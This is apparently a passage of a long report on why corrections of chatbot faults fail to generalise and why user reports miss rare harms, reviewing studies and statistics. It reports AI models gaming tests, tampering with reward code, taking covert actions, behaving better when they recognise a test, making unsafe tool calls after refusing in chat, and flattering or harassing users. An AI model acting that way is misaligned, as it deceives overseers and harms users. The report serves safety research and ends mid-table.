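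Outside tests have been small and provide little evidence about the correction. *goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 shortly before OpenAI explained the cause. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten attempts without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. The post cited such results as evidence against the idea that training on human feedback had caused the habit, and suggested that coding personas sometimes bring it out.

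These tests could miss the habit because, in OpenAI's data, it appeared in metaphors during ordinary work, and a question about a favourite word hardly invites a metaphor. Ten attempts are also too few to detect an occasional habit. If goblins appeared in 1% of answers, ten answers would contain none about 90% of the time. The post also quotes Arena, a website that compares models, which had plotted GPT models' use of creature words in its own traffic, with no instruction against them. This is a better kind of measurement, but it also predates any released model that could have had the corrected training.

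There is little later evidence. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and public discussion up to 1 October 2026 and finds that comparable measurements for the newest models "remain sparse". It mentions a note OpenAI published in September, with side-by-side examples, about stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Such examples can illustrate an improvement, but they don't show how often a habit occurs.

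A convincing follow-up study would count creature words in a large sample of ordinary conversations with a model trained entirely after the changes, and repeat the count for its successors. The prompt would have to contain no instruction against the words, because that instruction might account for an apparent success. The study would also have to record the exact model version. Wu and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company Xiaomi, which on 25 September 2026 replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name, so two tests a week apart could have measured different models.

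## Does the behaviour move to other situations or take another form?

A correction can survive further training and still fail in conversations that don't resemble the training examples. Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to stop praising loss-making business plans. The chatbot may still flatter a business owner when she asks it to fill in a loan application, because training never penalised flattery in that task. It may stop flattering her but start dismissing good plans. Or it may flatter her too subtly for her or the developer's tests to detect.

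Each possibility needs its own test. To see whether the fault survives elsewhere, the developer can give the model matching requests in situations where the fault was penalised and situations where it was not, before and after the correction. To see whether another fault has replaced it, the developer has to measure faults that nobody reported and compare the results with those of a model that had similar training without the penalty. Detecting a fault that has become harder to notice requires evidence that was not used in the correction, such as whether the figures in the loan application are true.

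### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a clear case of bad behaviour surviving correction in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats could work. The model learned to cheat, and it also developed harmful behaviour that nobody had rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

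The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced misaligned behaviour to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of runs would still misbehave in up to 14%.

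Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. This reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. They suggest that it breaks an association between cheating and general bad behaviour that the model learned in pretraining. Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models. But a company that learns of a fault from complaints can add only the wider safety training afterwards, because the other two measures change the training that caused the fault.

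Dubiński and colleagues looked for similar leftover behaviour in models trained on insecure code, the material that had made He and colleagues' second model broadly harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on such code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Misaligned answers to eight standard questions almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common when a system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a code template, but still made up only 0.41% of answers. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so the later training worked well but not perfectly.

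Mixing good and bad examples in one training run hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the template and 22.3% of the time with it. In another mixture, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A company that misses some bad responses when it cleans its data will usually train on this kind of mixture.

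After inoculation, the instruction used in training can also trigger misaligned behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly while instructing it to do so. When that instruction was present, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, or 21.6% if it had trained on another model's wrong answers instead of its own. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had used, so these rates may not apply to Claude.

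A model that refuses a harmful request in chat can also still act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version and two versions in which the model could use tools, for example to place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. A program checked the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool version.

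| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of these with an unsafe tool call, neutral system prompt | The same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R looks safest mainly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

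Refusal training more likely failed to extend to tool calls than pushed harm out of chat and into tools. The study didn't test the models before that training, so these figures don't show such a shift. The tool versions also differed from the chat versions in wording, because they named particular tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a clearer mismatch, in which a model refuses in its text but makes the forbidden call anyway.

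In four of the five models, an internal direction linked to refusal was less active when tools were available. Restoring its activity prevented some unsafe tool calls, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. A developer who corrects dangerous advice in a chatbot that can also use tools will have to train and test its tool use separately.

### Does consistency training teach judgement?

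If a behaviour depends on the situation, a developer can try to train the model to behave the same way across situations. For example, *consistency training* trains a model to answer a question with a hint just as it would without one. He and colleagues' cheating model followed similar hints.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. BCT fine-tunes the model on questions with hints, using the model's own hint-free answers as targets. ACT makes the model's internal states similar with and without the hint, and AttCT does the same for the model's attention to earlier tokens. RMCT uses reinforcement learning with the reward

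−(p − p₀)(y − p)

Here p is how often the model chooses the hinted option with the hint, and p₀ is how often it does so without it. For each sampled answer, y is 1 if the answer is the hinted option and 0 otherwise. If the hint raises the rate from 25% to 75%, the hinted option gets −0.125 and any other answer gets +0.375. Once the two rates are equal, every answer gets zero.

All four methods used the same 1,213 training questions, each preceded by a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". The researchers counted how often a wrong hint made a model choose the hinted option on questions it had answered correctly without the hint. They tested the kind of hint used in training and five other kinds, such as an earlier answer planted in the conversation.

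| Training | Gemma, trained hint | Gemma, other hints | Llama, trained hint | Llama, other hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained hint, but most had much less effect on the other hints. On Llama, BCT left the average rate unchanged but clearly displaced the behaviour, lowering the rate for some hints and raising it from 50.9% to 74.3% when the hint was an argument for a wrong option.

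Moving the hint also weakened the correction. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused, and BCT made Llama about a fifth more likely to follow it. RMCT on Llama held up best, removing 97% of these errors at the trained position and 62% at the end. Training with hints in several positions made BCT work at the end too, but on Llama this roughly halved its effect at the beginning.

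None of the methods taught the models to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers took questions that Gemma got wrong on its own and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma adopted the correct suggestion 62% of the time and the wrong one 57%. Afterwards, it adopted them 6% and 5% of the time. The other methods gave broadly similar results. So if a business owner rightly tells such a chatbot that it has left out the rent, it may not correct its answer.

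Models lose useful suggestions because they can meet the training goal by ignoring every hint. About 80% of the training hints were also wrong. The researchers tried correcting BCT's targets when the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They consider the approach of Wang and colleagues (2026) more promising. It used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, with hints that were right half the time, and the resulting models still performed well when the hint was right.

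Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tested for relapse by fine-tuning each corrected model on 2,000 harmless instruction examples. They did the same with the original models, a comparison missing from He and colleagues' full results for cheating. In the BCT-trained Gemma, this fine-tuning raised the rate of errors from the trained hint from 11.6% to 18.5%, undoing 19% of BCT's improvement. It raised the original Gemma's rate by more percentage points, from 49.0% to 58.9%.

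Harmless training had apparently made all the models more suggestible, corrected or not. After the researchers subtracted the original model's increase, none of the Gemma corrections showed a clear relapse. On Llama, ACT appeared to lose an extra 16% of its improvement, but the uncertainty range included zero. RMCT's rate on Llama rose from 4.2% to 19.2%. The original model's rate rose by about as many percentage points but far less in proportion, so whether RMCT relapsed depends on whether the increase is measured in percentage points or proportionally. The rise in cheating that He and colleagues saw after unrelated reasoning examples might have a similar explanation.

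### When another fault takes its place

A penalty tends to make close variants of the penalised behaviour more likely, but a quite different fault can also appear if training still rewards some kind of bad behaviour. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. By the end of training, one model's programs passed 86% of these tests but only 12% of the complete ones. When the researchers closed some of the loopholes, models switched to the ones that still earned a reward. When they rewarded real solutions instead, visible cheating declined, but it quickly returned after they brought back the faulty tests.

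A new habit that replaces the old one can also look like success. After RMCT, Gemma chose option D on 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that prefers D will often seem to resist hints towards other letters, so a test that measured only resistance to hints would have missed this habit. Under a stricter count that allowed for the preference, RMCT was no better than BCT when the hint came after the options.

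Correcting one fault can also reduce others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied this using a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to earn an undeserved reward. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and in the last one the model could change the code that calculated its reward. A model trained only on the earlier tasks occasionally changed that code. Retraining the model not to exploit the early tasks made this tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

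Later results also suggest that sycophancy and cheating are connected. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to cheat on programming tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it to be sycophantic raised its cheating rate from 4.2% to 28.3%. However, detectors transferred poorly between cheating and other faults, scoring 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper's corrections transferred in a similar pattern. A developer who trains away sycophancy may therefore see some benefit elsewhere but can't assume that more serious cheating has gone too.

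Hahm and colleagues linked unrelated behaviours by training models on documents about invented characters with two habits each. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The trained models showed neither habit at first. When the researchers then fine-tuned them only on duck-like explanations of science, the models also began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. Without the documents, the same fine-tuning didn't produce it.

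The link was fairly specific. When the researchers trained one of the models on other habits, such as explaining science like a teacher, the unwanted habit appeared in at most 10% of answers. Links could also form chains. The researchers added documents in which another character discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on duck-like explanations then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had combined such explanations with recommending whisky.

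To break the link, Hahm and colleagues used NPO on 1,000 examples of the unwanted habit before fine-tuning the model on the harmless one. The model still learned the harmless habit, and the unwanted one appeared in 0% of answers for all three characters. Denison and colleagues achieved only a partial reduction, but their problem was harder because they corrected one fault and looked for an effect on another. Hahm and colleagues penalised the same fault they planned to measure, and they call their result only a proof of principle.

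Such links also occur between ordinary qualities of a chatbot. Hahm and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who found that training models to respond more warmly can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A company that makes its chatbot warmer after complaints that it is cold should test the new version for sycophancy before releasing it, even if no user has complained about that.

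### When the fault becomes harder to notice

Penalising the visible signs of a fault can teach a model to conceal it. A fall in the fault's measured rate can also be misleading because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's reasoning models to consult written rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across a wide range of tests unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions in the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, but some serious failures remained.

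The models' written reasoning often included the possibility that the situation was a test. The researchers found evidence that this recognition affected behaviour, with covert actions becoming rarer when models treated the situation as a test and more common when they didn't. Part of the fall to 0.4% may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, so the result is encouraging but may overstate how much behaviour improved in ordinary use.

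Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. If training raises recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model's behaviour outside recognised tests hasn't changed. To distinguish a real improvement from better test recognition, a developer needs tests that closely resemble real use, or measurements from real conversations.

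Besides observing their models' behaviour, Beigi and colleagues showed them fixed solutions to programming problems and asked whether each was correct, whether the faulty tests would accept it and why. Models trained with the correct reward cheated little but could still identify ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. That knowledge made a rapid return to cheating possible. But like the toxic neurons that survived in GPT-2, it doesn't by itself prove that the model still tends to misbehave.

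### How common is each pattern?

Behaviour corrected in one situation commonly survives in others. This happened in Anthropic's programming tasks, in refusals by five different models and under all four methods of consistency training. It is to be expected, since training examples cover only some of the situations in which a chatbot works. OpenAI's goblin habit, by contrast, spread from one personality to other conversations, so developers can't assume that either a habit or its correction will stay where training put it. The size of the problem varies widely, from 0.41% of answers in GPT-4o after 10,000 good examples to more than half of the refused requests in Qwen3-14B.

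A different fault can replace the corrected one, but this is less predictable. It seems most likely when the reward still has a loophole, as in Beigi and colleagues' programming tasks. Hahm and colleagues showed that unrelated faults can emerge together, but they linked those faults deliberately and leave open whether similar links arise in large-scale pretraining. Denison and colleagues found that training against one fault can also weaken another.

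For ordinary chatbots, the evidence that corrections make faults harder to notice is the most limited. The Apollo Research and OpenAI study gives serious reason for concern that advanced models recognise tests, but it examined covert actions in constructed situations. None of these studies measures how often correcting flattery or a verbal tic merely hides the habit. A developer should therefore first test for the reported fault in new kinds of conversation and with tools, where failures are already well documented.

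## Why do reports miss rare and unnoticed harms?

A developer can correct a fault only after learning that it exists. User reports work well for a verbal tic, because many people see and recognise it, but badly for a harmful answer that appears once in 100,000 conversations or for one that pleases the person who receives it.

### Two reports among half a million complaints

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot each week, and one in 100,000 contains a harmful answer. That is 1,000 conversations a week. If a fifth of the affected users notice the harm and 1% of those report it, the developer gets two reports. Suppose also that one conversation in 200 leads to a report of an ordinary problem, such as a wrong date or an unhelpful refusal. The two reports then arrive among 500,000 others, and an employee who read 1,000 randomly chosen reports every week would find a report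 of harm about once every five years.

The expected number of reports is

N × h × n × r

where N is the number of conversations, h the share that are harmful, n the share of affected users who notice, and r the share of those who report. The developer sees only the product. Two reports could mean 1,000 harmful conversations, as here, or only ten if every user notices and a fifth of them report it.

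An automatic checker that reads every conversation doesn't depend on n or r, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then finds 990 of the 1,000 and raises about 100,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is

s × h / (s × h + f × (1 − h))

where s is the share of harmful conversations it catches and f is its false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000. If a person needs three minutes to review an alarm, reviewing all of them would take about 5,000 hours a week, the work of roughly 125 full-time employees. The checker still finds almost 500 times as many harmful conversations as users report.

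### What companies have measured

Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, which they call *disempowerment potential*. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential in the rest from none to severe.

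The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion or made up information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe distortion of value judgements, where users leave moral questions to the chatbot, occurred in one in 2,100 conversations, and severe distortion of actions, where they hand over many of their decisions, occurred in one in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

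The researchers looked for signs of actual harm as well as potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, because people may not realise what has happened or may never return to the chatbot to mention it.

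This table gives OpenAI's estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
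| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't simply be added. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new estimates of these shares. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure, which comes to about 1.35 million people a week at 900 million users.

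These figures measure how many people were in distress, not how many answers were bad. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced inadequate responses in real conversations by 65% for psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. But these relative reductions don't show how many bad answers remain.

Later test results allow a rough guess at how often serious faults occur. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, says that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. If 1% of answers to the 0.05% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts also broke the policies in real use, one message in 200,000 would receive such an answer. At the earlier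 model's 14% failure rate, it would be about one in 14,000. Real conversations may be easier or harder than simulated ones, but one in 100,000 is a plausible order of magnitude for a serious fault.

All estimates of rare events are sensitive to false alarms. A checker flags a share m = s × h + f × (1 − h) of conversations, so the true share is

h = (m − f) / (s − f)

If the checker in the Claude study caught 90% of severe belief distortion and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other conversations, the measured rate of 0.076% would correspond to a true rate of 0.029%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is good agreement, but it doesn't rule out errors of that size, because a moderate case that the model rated as severe still counts as within one level. But the initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations,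 which would make the measured rate too low.

The problem is worse for OpenAI's figure on psychosis and mania, which is 0.01% of messages. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% could produce that figure even if there were no real cases. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change significantly. Outside researchers can't easily check such estimates because, as Anthropic acknowledges, they must use either analyses published by the companies or public datasets that lean towards casual use.

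Putting the measured 0.076% into the example, and leaving the other assumptions as they were, gives these weekly figures:

| | Assumed harm, 1 in 100,000 | Severe potential distortion of beliefs, 0.076% |
|---|---|---|
| Affected conversations | 1,000 | 76,000 |
| Users who notice (20%) | 200 | 15,200 |
| Users who report (1% of those) | 2 | 152 |
| Correct alarms from the checker | 990 | 75,240 |
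| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 99,900 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1% | 43% |

The same checker is far more useful for the more common problem. User reports still make up only about one in 3,300 complaints.

Good figures for noticing and reporting are harder to find. Visitors to Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged 0.11% of responses as inappropriate, but this doesn't show how many inappropriate responses they didn't flag. The assumption that a fifth of users notice is probably too generous for distorted beliefs, because people are unlikely to hold a belief they recognise as false.

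### Who doesn't report

Some users like harmful answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This pattern held for beliefs, value judgements and actions, and was consistent across subject areas.

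These ratings applied to whole conversations, so users may have liked something else about them. The study also couldn't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. But if users had found these conversations unpleasant, the ratings should have been lower. The result fits the GPT-4o update, where approval from users helped OpenAI decide to release a model that flattered them.

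Some users don't report a harmful answer because they can't tell that it's wrong. In some conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events, such as technical glitches, proved a conspiracy against them, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. Users without delusions can also miss errors. A patient who asks a chatbot about a drug because she doesn't know the right dose may not recognize a wrong one, so she is unlikely to report it.

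Some people discover the harm too late to give feedback. Ratings fell well below average when the conversation contained signs that a user's actions or value judgements had been distorted, often including expressions of regret. People evidently do give negative feedback once they recognise a problem. But the owner of the loss-making business may need a year to find out that the chatbot's praise was wrong, and by then she is unlikely to look for the old conversation and rate it.

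A harmful conversation may also stay hidden from everyone except the user. Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29, had confided for months in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. According to NPR, her parents and best friend didn't know how much she was suffering, and her human therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. Her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations months after her death. The conversations don't establish that the chatbot contributed to her death, but the people close to her couldn't have reported a bad answer while she was alive because they didn't know about them.

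OpenAI has tried to involve relatives by sending parents safety notifications about their teenagers' chatbot use. These notifications can also fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures.

Third parties usually have no way to complain. In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing one side of the story, and told some users to leave them. Users also sent relatives and former partners messages that Claude had written. These people had no thumbs-down button and may not have known that a chatbot was involved.

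Collecting more ratings would help find rare faults that users recognise, but it wouldn't correct this bias. If users give harmful answers more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, ten times as many ratings will contain about ten times as many misleading thumbs-up.

The bias also makes trends hard to interpret. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. One possible reason is that users reported fewer basic mistakes because better models made fewer of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling. If 400 complaints about basic mistakes disappear, the troubling share rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed.

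### Training on a rare report

Even if one of the two reports reaches the right employee, on-policy training will rarely encounter the fault. The chance that one given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once is called the *elicitation probability*. If this is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 sampled responses contain no bad one is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If a chatbot gives a bad answer once in 10,000 responses, a training set of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing nothing to penalise. The developer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With GRPO, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight responses would contain a bad answer, and the other groups would contribute nothing to the correction.

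In ordinary reinforcement learning, the average push against a bad response is weak when that response is rare. If a bad response earns −1 and every other response earns 0, the average reward is −p, where p is the probability of the bad response. If each response counts as a single choice, the derivative of this average with respect to the bad response's score is −p(1 − p). Its size is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.0001 when p is 1 in 10,000, which is 2,500 times smaller. On-policy training therefore slows down as the fault gets rarer, and may almost stop while the fault still affects many people. With 100 million conversations a week, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 bad answers a week.

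The developer can train on the stored flagged response instead, for example with DPO. But Ren and Sutherland found that penalising a response the model is already very unlikely to give can shift probability to the responses it was already most likely to give, including other bad ones. One example also does little to show the model which other answers share the fault.

A report is much more valuable if it includes the whole conversation, because a fault that is rare on average may be common in a few situations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the model then fails one time in ten. The overall rate is one in 100,000, but 50 new responses to the reported conversation would include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. On-policy training could then use that conversation and similar ones.

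Anthropic could use this approach because it receives the full text of a conversation when a Claude user rates it. The approach would work less well if the behaviour depended on something outside the text, such as the stored user profiles in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

A reward model can apply a complaint to many new responses, but a few examples carry little weight in it. Training minimises the average loss over all the preference pairs, and two pairs among 500,000 contribute only 0.0004% of them. Other pairs may also contradict them. Suppose the data contain 100 similar comparisons between an answer that confirms a user's suspicion and one that questions it, and people preferred the confirmation in 98. If the reward model treats these comparisons alike, its best fit is the score difference at which σ equals 0.98, so the confirming answer leads by

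ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9 points

The two complaints reduce this lead but don't reverse it. The developer could repeat them thousands of times in the training data, but the reward model might then learn incidental details, such as a name or a phrase, instead of the fault.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses scores disempowering answers lower. They sampled 32 responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 artificial prompts chosen because they were likely to elicit such answers, then had the reward model pick the best response from increasingly large sets. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the sets grew, though it should have fallen if the model reliably scored them lower.

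The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the automatic grader sometimes graded very similar answers differently. The reward model also did better than users' raw ratings would suggest, since it didn't strongly favour the harmful answers. But training a chatbot is unlikely to remove a fault that has little effect on the scores used to train it.

### Checking whether a rare fault has gone

Suppose the developer tests a newly trained model on 3,000 suitable prompts and finds no failures. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about one in 1,000. The developer can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. An uncorrected model that fails once in 100,000 responses would pass the same test 97% of the time.

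If n tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. A correction that halved the rate to one in 200,000 would be worthwhile, but it would have only a 22% chance of passing, because 300,000 tests would contain 1.5 failures on average. A checker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 300 acceptable answers, which somebody would have to review.

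Developers can make failures more frequent in tests by choosing difficult prompts. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automatic evaluation scored the updated GPT-5 as 91% compliant, compared with 77% for the previous version. A difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, so the improvement doesn't directly show how many harmful answers the update prevents.

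Deciding what counts as a failure is also hard. When mental health professionals judged whether responses in OpenAI's evaluations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

Counting user reports is even slower. Suppose reports of a harm arrive independently, averaging two a week before a correction and one a week afterwards. Even without the correction, about 41% of weeks would have one report or none by chance.

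Over w weeks on each side, the developer would expect 2w reports before the correction and w afterwards. The variance of such a count equals its average, so the expected difference, measured in standard deviations, is

(2w − w) / √(2w + w) = √(w/3)

This reaches 2, the usual threshold for distinguishing a change from chance, after twelve weeks on each side. Because the actual counts vary, a real halving would pass the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 24 weeks on each side.

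A chatbot could easily change again before the count is complete. OpenAI, for example, released a major update to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks. News coverage or a more visible report button could also change the number of reports, even if the model stayed the same.

### Replika's users did complain

Complaints may also fail to stop a harm that is common and easy to notice. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika, Luka's companion chatbot, written on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. After removing very short and long reviews, they used software to select 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints about unwanted sexual behaviour, and human annotators confirmed 800.

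Many reviewers had already tried to stop the behaviour. In 22.1% of the 800 reviews, they described sexual advances that continued after they objected. In 10.6%, they said safety measures had failed, including downvoting responses, telling the chatbot to stop, and choosing a non-romantic relationship. One reviewer had selected the "brother" setting to avoid advances and still received them. Another had repeatedly downvoted the chatbot's attempts to start a relationship. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

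Luka's chief executive said that by August 2021, Replika was running on the company's own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that most Replika users were young men, who were more likely to start offensive conversations, and warn that training on their feedback might serve other groups badly. If many users rewarded sexual replies, their ratings could have outweighed the downvotes from people who wanted a friend. The researchers had no access to the training data, so this is only a possible explanation.

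The complaints continued for years and became more common after Replika began sending selfies in September 2022. They peaked at 2.97% of monthly reviews around December, when Replika's company, Luka, extended erotic selfies to male avatars. Italy's data protection authority then barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka restricted erotic roleplay, and complaints about sexual harassment fell significantly.

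This sequence suggests that pressure from a regulator and restrictions on a feature did more to reduce harassment than individual complaints had. But media criticism came at about the same time. Harassment complaints were also measured as a share of all reviews, so reviews protesting against the controversial removal of erotic roleplay could have lowered that share even if harassment had continued.

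The reviews are good evidence that users noticed the behaviour and found the available controls ineffective. They can't show how often it occurred, because people choose whether to write a review and the study didn't observe their conversations. The annotators removed false positives but didn't check all the reviews that GPT-3.5 had rejected, so they may have missed some complaints.

The company also had a financial reason to keep the behaviour. In 11.6% of the 800 reviews, users described a sales tactic in which Replika began a sexual conversation or sent a blurred picture and then asked them to pay for a subscription. Without Luka's internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether the company tried and failed to train the unwanted advances away, or tolerated them because they helped sell subscriptions.

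## What can find and correct harms that users do not report?

A developer who can't rely on reports has to look for failures before users run into them. If the developer knows which harm to look for, about a thousand test prompts can help predict the worst answers among many thousands, and the developer can build hundreds of training examples from one observed failure. To find harms that nobody has thought of, the developer has to search real or simulated conversations.

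### Forecasting from a small test

Even a test without failures contains information about rare harms, because some prompts come closer than others to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict how a model will behave on up to a thousand times as many prompts as the test included.

They first estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt. A developer can do this by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones or, more cheaply, by computing the probability of one particular bad answer. Each prompt then gets the score

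ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Write ψ(n) for the score that one prompt in n reaches. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest score is an estimate of ψ(1,000) and the tenth highest an estimate of ψ(100). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ψ(n) = a log n + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release. The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the predicted score back into a probability.

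In this example, the test gives the first two rows and the line gives the other two:

| Prompt | −log p | ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) |
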